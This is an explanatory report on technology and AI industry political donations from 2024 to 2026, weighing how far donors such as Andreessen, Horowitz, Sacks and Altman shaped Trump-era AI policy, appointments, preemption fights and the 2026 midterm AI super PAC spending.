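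Andreessen ranked tax first. Horowitz may have cared more about AI. He called Europe's precautionary approach to new technology "probably the most concerning thing for me". Both men also resented their lack of access to Biden. They had worked with earlier presidents, and Horowitz recalled that Barack Obama had always been interested in what technologists thought. Bloomberg reported that under Biden they got meetings with officials but not with the president. So their complaint was partly about status, though they also believed the officials they met weren't listening.

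Horowitz changed course in October, telling staff in a memo that he and his wife Felicia would make a significant donation to support Harris, who had been "a great friend to both of us". Friendship seems to have been the main reason. *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (Carson and McBride, 2024) reported that he still called the Biden administration's policies on crypto and AI destructive and did not endorse Harris's, which he said she had yet to set out. He gave $2.5 million to Black PAC, a super PAC, the same amount he gave to Right for America.

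AI was a real motive for both men, but most of the money went to crypto causes. The firm gave crypto super PACs ten times what the founders gave Right for America, and Fairshake chose candidates regardless of their views on AI. In the 2024 cycle, the crypto industry spent $40 million to help elect Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, to the Senate, and $10 million each on Democrats in Michigan and Arizona.

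### Other donors to Trump

Sacks, better known as a fundraiser than as a donor, gave $400,000, while his June fundraiser brought in $12 million. In July he posted a list of Trump supporters in technology that included Leone, Lonsdale and Helberg. Leone was also a key figure in Right for America, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

Shaun Maguire, another Sequoia partner, promised Trump $300,000 after a New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felonies in May, and later raised the sum to $800,000. The timing suggests he was reacting to the prosecution, and AI had no obvious part in his decision. Leone and Lonsdale both had AI investments to protect, but they gave to America PAC, which campaigned on Trump's whole programme, so it is hard to tell from their gifts what they wanted on AI.

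### What Harris's donors wanted

Many of Harris's technology donors had the same complaints about Biden as Andreessen and Horowitz, and hoped she would be easier on the industry over antitrust and cryptocurrency. Shannon Nash, who founded the group Tech4Kamala, told Bloomberg that Harris was "listening to tech" and that the country needed a president who would work with the industry on rules. Harris's campaign encouraged these hopes by meeting business leaders almost weekly. She also promised a regulatory framework for crypto and stopped talking about Biden's tax on unrealised gains.

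Personal ties mattered too. Harris was born in Oakland, had relatives who worked in technology and had known several of the industry's leaders for years. Bloomberg reported that Hoffman was among those who found her easier to sell to Silicon Valley than Biden. He was a founding investor in OpenAI, but his support for Democrats was long-standing and covered far more than one industry. Harris mentioned AI, blockchain and quantum computing in her economic speech in Pittsburgh, but AI was not prominent among her donors' reasons for giving.

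Some donors gave simply because they opposed Trump. Reed Hastings gave $6.9 million to the Republican Accountability PAC, which was founded by conservatives who oppose Trump and whose purpose was unrelated to technology policy.

Moskovitz had the strongest connection to AI of any large Democratic donor. Besides his stake in Anthropic, he is a major funder of AI safety work through his philanthropy. An AI motive is plausible, but his gifts don't establish one. Most of the money went to a super PAC that supported Harris on every issue, and he had given Democrats large sums for years. Bloomberg reported in October that he had given $30 million to Harris's campaign, but a gift that size must have gone to an outside group, and was presumably part of the $38 million.

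Eric Schmidt, another Anthropic investor, was among the big donors to Senate Majority PAC, which supports Democratic Senate candidates. Bloomberg did not report the amount.

### Sam Altman

The clearest evidence of AI as a motive comes from much smaller donations. The Daily Dot's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman only donated to two senators in 2023* reported that Altman gave just under $300,000 that year. About $200,000 supported Biden's re-election, and $82,000 went to the Democratic National Committee and Democratic organisations in 39 states. He also gave $3,300 each to Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee and had made AI regulation a priority, and Senator Kyrsten Sinema, an independent who belonged to the Senate's AI caucus.

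In October 2024, Altman gave $3,300 each to two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn. Massoglia presents this as part of a shift in his loyalties. The donations are weak evidence of that, since the $6,600 total was about 2 percent of what he had given the year before, and he had already donated to a Republican congressman in 2018. Cruz was the senior Republican on the committee that Cantwell chaired. Altman seems to have given to the people who would write AI law, regardless of party.

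The larger change came after Trump won. In December, Altman announced a personal gift of $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and said that Trump would "lead our country into the age of A.I." The gift was more than three times what he gave in 2023.

### Money given after the vote

An inaugural fund pays for the ceremonies and parties when a president takes office, so donations to it cannot affect the election. Companies may give to one directly. Amazon, Meta, Google and Nvidia each gave Trump's fund $1 million, as did two smaller AI companies, Perplexity and C3.AI. Microsoft gave $750,000. Amazon also streamed the ceremony, a service worth another $1 million. Public Citizen put the technology industry's total, excluding crypto companies, at $35 million, about 15 percent of the $239 million the fund raised.

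These gifts show that the companies wanted good relations with the new president, but they are poor evidence of who people at those companies had wanted to win. Google's employees, for example, had overwhelmingly backed Harris, but the company gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

Some gifts made after the vote count towards the 2024 cycle's totals because they arrived by 31 December. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, gave $1 million in the last weeks of the year to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Like the $23 million for Fairshake, his gift came too late to influence the 2024 result.

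Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million about a week before the January 2025 inauguration, which puts the gift in the 2026 cycle. The donation was five times Altman's own inaugural donation and, as of October 2025, the only federal contribution the company had disclosed. Tools for Humanity scans people's irises to prove they are human and not AI, and it is also behind the cryptocurrency Worldcoin, so it had an interest in both AI and crypto policy.

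## Did the donors' move to Trump shape later AI policy?

Trump gave his main AI job to one of his fundraisers. On 5 December 2024, a month after the election, he chose David Sacks as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as Lai and Lowenkron reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). Some donors, and some people who had only worked with donors, also took federal posts involving AI.

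| Person | Tie to the 2024 donors | Post | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Gave $400,000 and hosted a $12 million fundraiser | White House AI and crypto adviser | Left in March 2026 to co-chair the president's science council |
| Elon Musk | Gave $291.5 million | Led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort | Left in May 2025 |
| Jacob Helberg | Donor | Under secretary of state for economic affairs | Won Senate confirmation in October 2025 |
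| Sriram Krishnan | Former partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Senior White House adviser on AI policy | Worked with Sacks |
| Scott Kupor | Former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Head of the government's personnel agency | A vice chair of Trump's AI task force in late 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Former executive at Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers | Director of the White House science and technology office | Still director in December 2026 |

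Musk's job was to cut spending and staff, not to write AI rules. Kratsios had already served in Trump's first White House, which could explain his return without donor influence. The appointments of Krishnan and Kupor suggest donor influence more strongly, since both came from a firm whose founders had complained that Biden's White House ignored them.

Sacks had the most direct influence on AI policy and the most obvious conflict of interest. He served as a "special government employee", a part-time status with looser ethics rules. Public Citizen cites a New York Times investigation that found he kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, but Sacks rejected that account. Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) reported that he left the post after using up the 130 days the status allowed.

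The science council he moved to also included people who hadn't backed Trump in 2024, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who joined in March 2026.

### What the donors asked for and what they got

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the most detailed public list of complaints in 2024, and by the end of 2025 they had got most of what they wanted.

| What they wanted in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
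| No tax on unrealised gains | Biden's proposal died with his administration |
| An end to lawsuits against crypto companies | The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against the exchange Coinbase in February 2025 |
| AI rules that don't favour the largest companies | The July 2025 AI Action Plan backed open-weight models, which smaller companies can download and adapt |
| A hearing at the White House | Two former colleagues took federal posts, and Andreessen helped staff DOGE |

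The AI Action Plan set out more than 90 federal actions, mostly to speed up AI development, build data centres and promote American technology abroad. But it also called for research on how AI models work internally and for better ways to test them. Safety researchers had wanted both, and Andreessen and Horowitz had not asked for either.

Two of the industry's biggest demands after the election were missing from the donors' 2024 list. One was preemption, federal action to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

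Sam Altman donated to Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn shortly before the 2024 election. The donations may have gained him a hearing, but they did not secure the moratorium. Cruz led the push for it in the Senate. Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it and co-sponsored the amendment that killed the moratorium. Cruz also voted for the amendment.

Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. Because a president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, the order also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft legislation for Congress. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in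 a database of AI policy documents, lists the resulting framework as a proposal that would preempt state laws rather than an enacted law.

The other demand was looser controls on chip exports. The Trump administration dropped Biden's worldwide licensing scheme in May 2025. That summer it let Nvidia resume sales of a less powerful chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. Public Citizen attributes much of this to the relationship between Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who also attended a $1 million-a-head fundraising dinner for the super PAC MAGA Inc. Huang was not one of Trump's large donors in 2024, so his success looks more like a result of access he gained after the election.

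### The case for influence

Public Citizen argues that technology companies and executives spent at least $653 million to win favour with Trump and Republicans, and in return received contracts, appointments, weaker enforcement of the law and help against state AI laws. Massoglia, writing for the Brennan Center, argues more narrowly that much of the Action Plan repeats the talking points of AI lobbyists, and that the industry's investments in federal policy "are already paying dividends".

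The $653 million is a poor measure of what the AI industry spent to influence policy. Musk, his companies, and Jeffrey and Janine Yass account for $477 million of it. About $242 million of the total was inaugural donations, money for the 2026 elections and other payments, such as legal settlements with Trump. Most of that $242 million came too late to explain the decisions Trump made in his first days in office, though it could have helped donors keep his goodwill.

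In January 2025, Trump said the executives were "not going to get anything from me". Sacks defended the policies on their merits. In a post on X quoted by CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, he called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and said it could make the country lose the AI race with China. Neither statement rules out donor influence, since a donor can sincerely believe in a policy that also makes him money.

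The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that donors bought the repeal of Biden's order. Trump told a crowd in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel the order on his first day back in office. The Republican platform, released on 8 July 2024, repeated the promise and called for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Sacks had held his fundraiser a month earlier, but Andreessen and Horowitz had not yet endorsed Trump, and nearly all of Musk's money came later. Trump's replacement order of 23 January 2025 also gave "human flourishing" as an aim, so at least some of its language came from the platform.

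Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on his first day. He would very likely have revoked the AI order even if no technology investor had given him money.

The benefits extended beyond Trump's donors. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI would all gain from preemption, and all four lobbied for it, according to Public Citizen. Employees at Google, Microsoft and Meta had overwhelmingly backed Harris. OpenAI spent more than $1.7 million on federal lobbying in the first six months of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. Lobbying and Trump's existing dislike of regulation could explain much of the policy even if campaign donations had no effect.

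Musk's experience fits neither side of the argument well. His donations gave him extraordinary access, but the budget bill that Trump signed in July 2025 ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars, including Teslas. Musk had publicly attacked the bill and fallen out with Trump a month earlier, but the break didn't last. According to Public Citizen, Musk and his companies have given $70 million to support Republicans in the 2026 cycle. By May 2026, Musk was again calling the president about AI policy.

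The donations could also have shaped AI policy by helping Trump win. A Harris administration would probably have kept all or much of Biden's AI order. If Musk's money decided the election, as he has claimed, it greatly affected AI policy, even though he asked for little on the subject.

### Access, in an experiment and in the White House

There is better evidence that campaign contributions buy access than that they buy decisions. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether they buy access in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). For their experiment, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with group members who had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly varied whether the request described these members as donors or only as constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four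 times as often when the offices knew the members were donors.

The attendees in both groups were donors, so differences in their wealth or political activity cannot explain the result. But the experiment measured who from Congress came to a meeting, not what they did afterwards, and it did not involve a president. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed earlier studies of votes in Congress in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect on votes or were associated with less support for the donors' positions.

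The clearest example of access in AI policy came in May 2026. Anthropic had limited the release of a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding security flaws. In response, the White House drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Technology companies wanted no more than 14 days.

Trump postponed the order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had already left his White House post, called the president that day to object, and that Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls. Semafor reported that the effort worked because the callers had allies on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff.

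Trump may already have agreed with the callers. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump himself said only that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026).

Donations also don't explain who won the argument that day. Zuckerberg was not a 2024 donor. OpenAI supported the order, and its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had by then given $25 million to MAGA Inc. Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a 30-day window. The callers had won a delay. The final window was a third as long as the original, but still more than twice as long as the companies had asked for.

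### Does policy still match what the donors wanted?

Federal AI policy at the end of 2026 relies on voluntary agreements. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explained that the June order did not give the government power to approve or block a model's release. The administration did not publish the framework for the order's voluntary reviews. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from advocates of AI regulation, asked Trump to release it.

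On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They promised internal safety controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it has no legal force.

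The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed dates with Trump's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They must have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

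The task force has 120 days from mid-October to decide how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it had commissioned the science council Sacks moved to in March to write a report on the risks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents.

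Andreessen and Horowitz have therefore got rid of Biden's mandatory reporting, but the federal government is still involved in AI safety. It again wants to examine advanced models before release and to hear about problems quickly. Mythos and later incidents pushed policy in that direction despite objections from some of Trump's biggest donors. The accord is also unlikely to ease Andreessen's fear of an AI cartel, since its six signatories are among the largest AI companies. Congress has still not passed the national law the industry wants, which would override state AI laws.

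### The money that followed

The same donors now give money specifically to influence AI policy. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and one national set of AI rules. The Brockmans also gave it $25 million, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). The network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

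Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that the two investors funded in 2024, but it judges candidates on AI instead of cryptocurrency. America PAC, by contrast, backed Trump's whole programme. Voters may not notice the difference, because Leading the Future's advertisements often avoid the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI explicitly.

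The Brockmans gave their other $25 million to MAGA Inc. for a different purpose. The gift looks much more like an attempt to gain or keep Trump's goodwill than an attempt to change who governs, because they made it after he had taken office and he cannot run again. They also had no history of political giving on that scale.

Anthropic spent company money on the opposing side. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes blocking state AI laws unless there are adequate federal safeguards. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation raised vast sums.

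Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is public only because Anthropic announced it, since the group does not disclose its donors. The money can be used to educate the public about AI policy but not for election campaigns, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The gift can still free other donors' money for elections, so the restriction matters less than it seems to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million to the related super PAC network, Public First, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

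AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores, who was Leading the Future's main target, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

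In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026), Molly White said such spending was mainly a message to other candidates. The message was weaker by November. In the industry's most expensive competitive general election race, super PACs spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

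Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Any national law overriding state AI rules will therefore need their support from January 2027. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.
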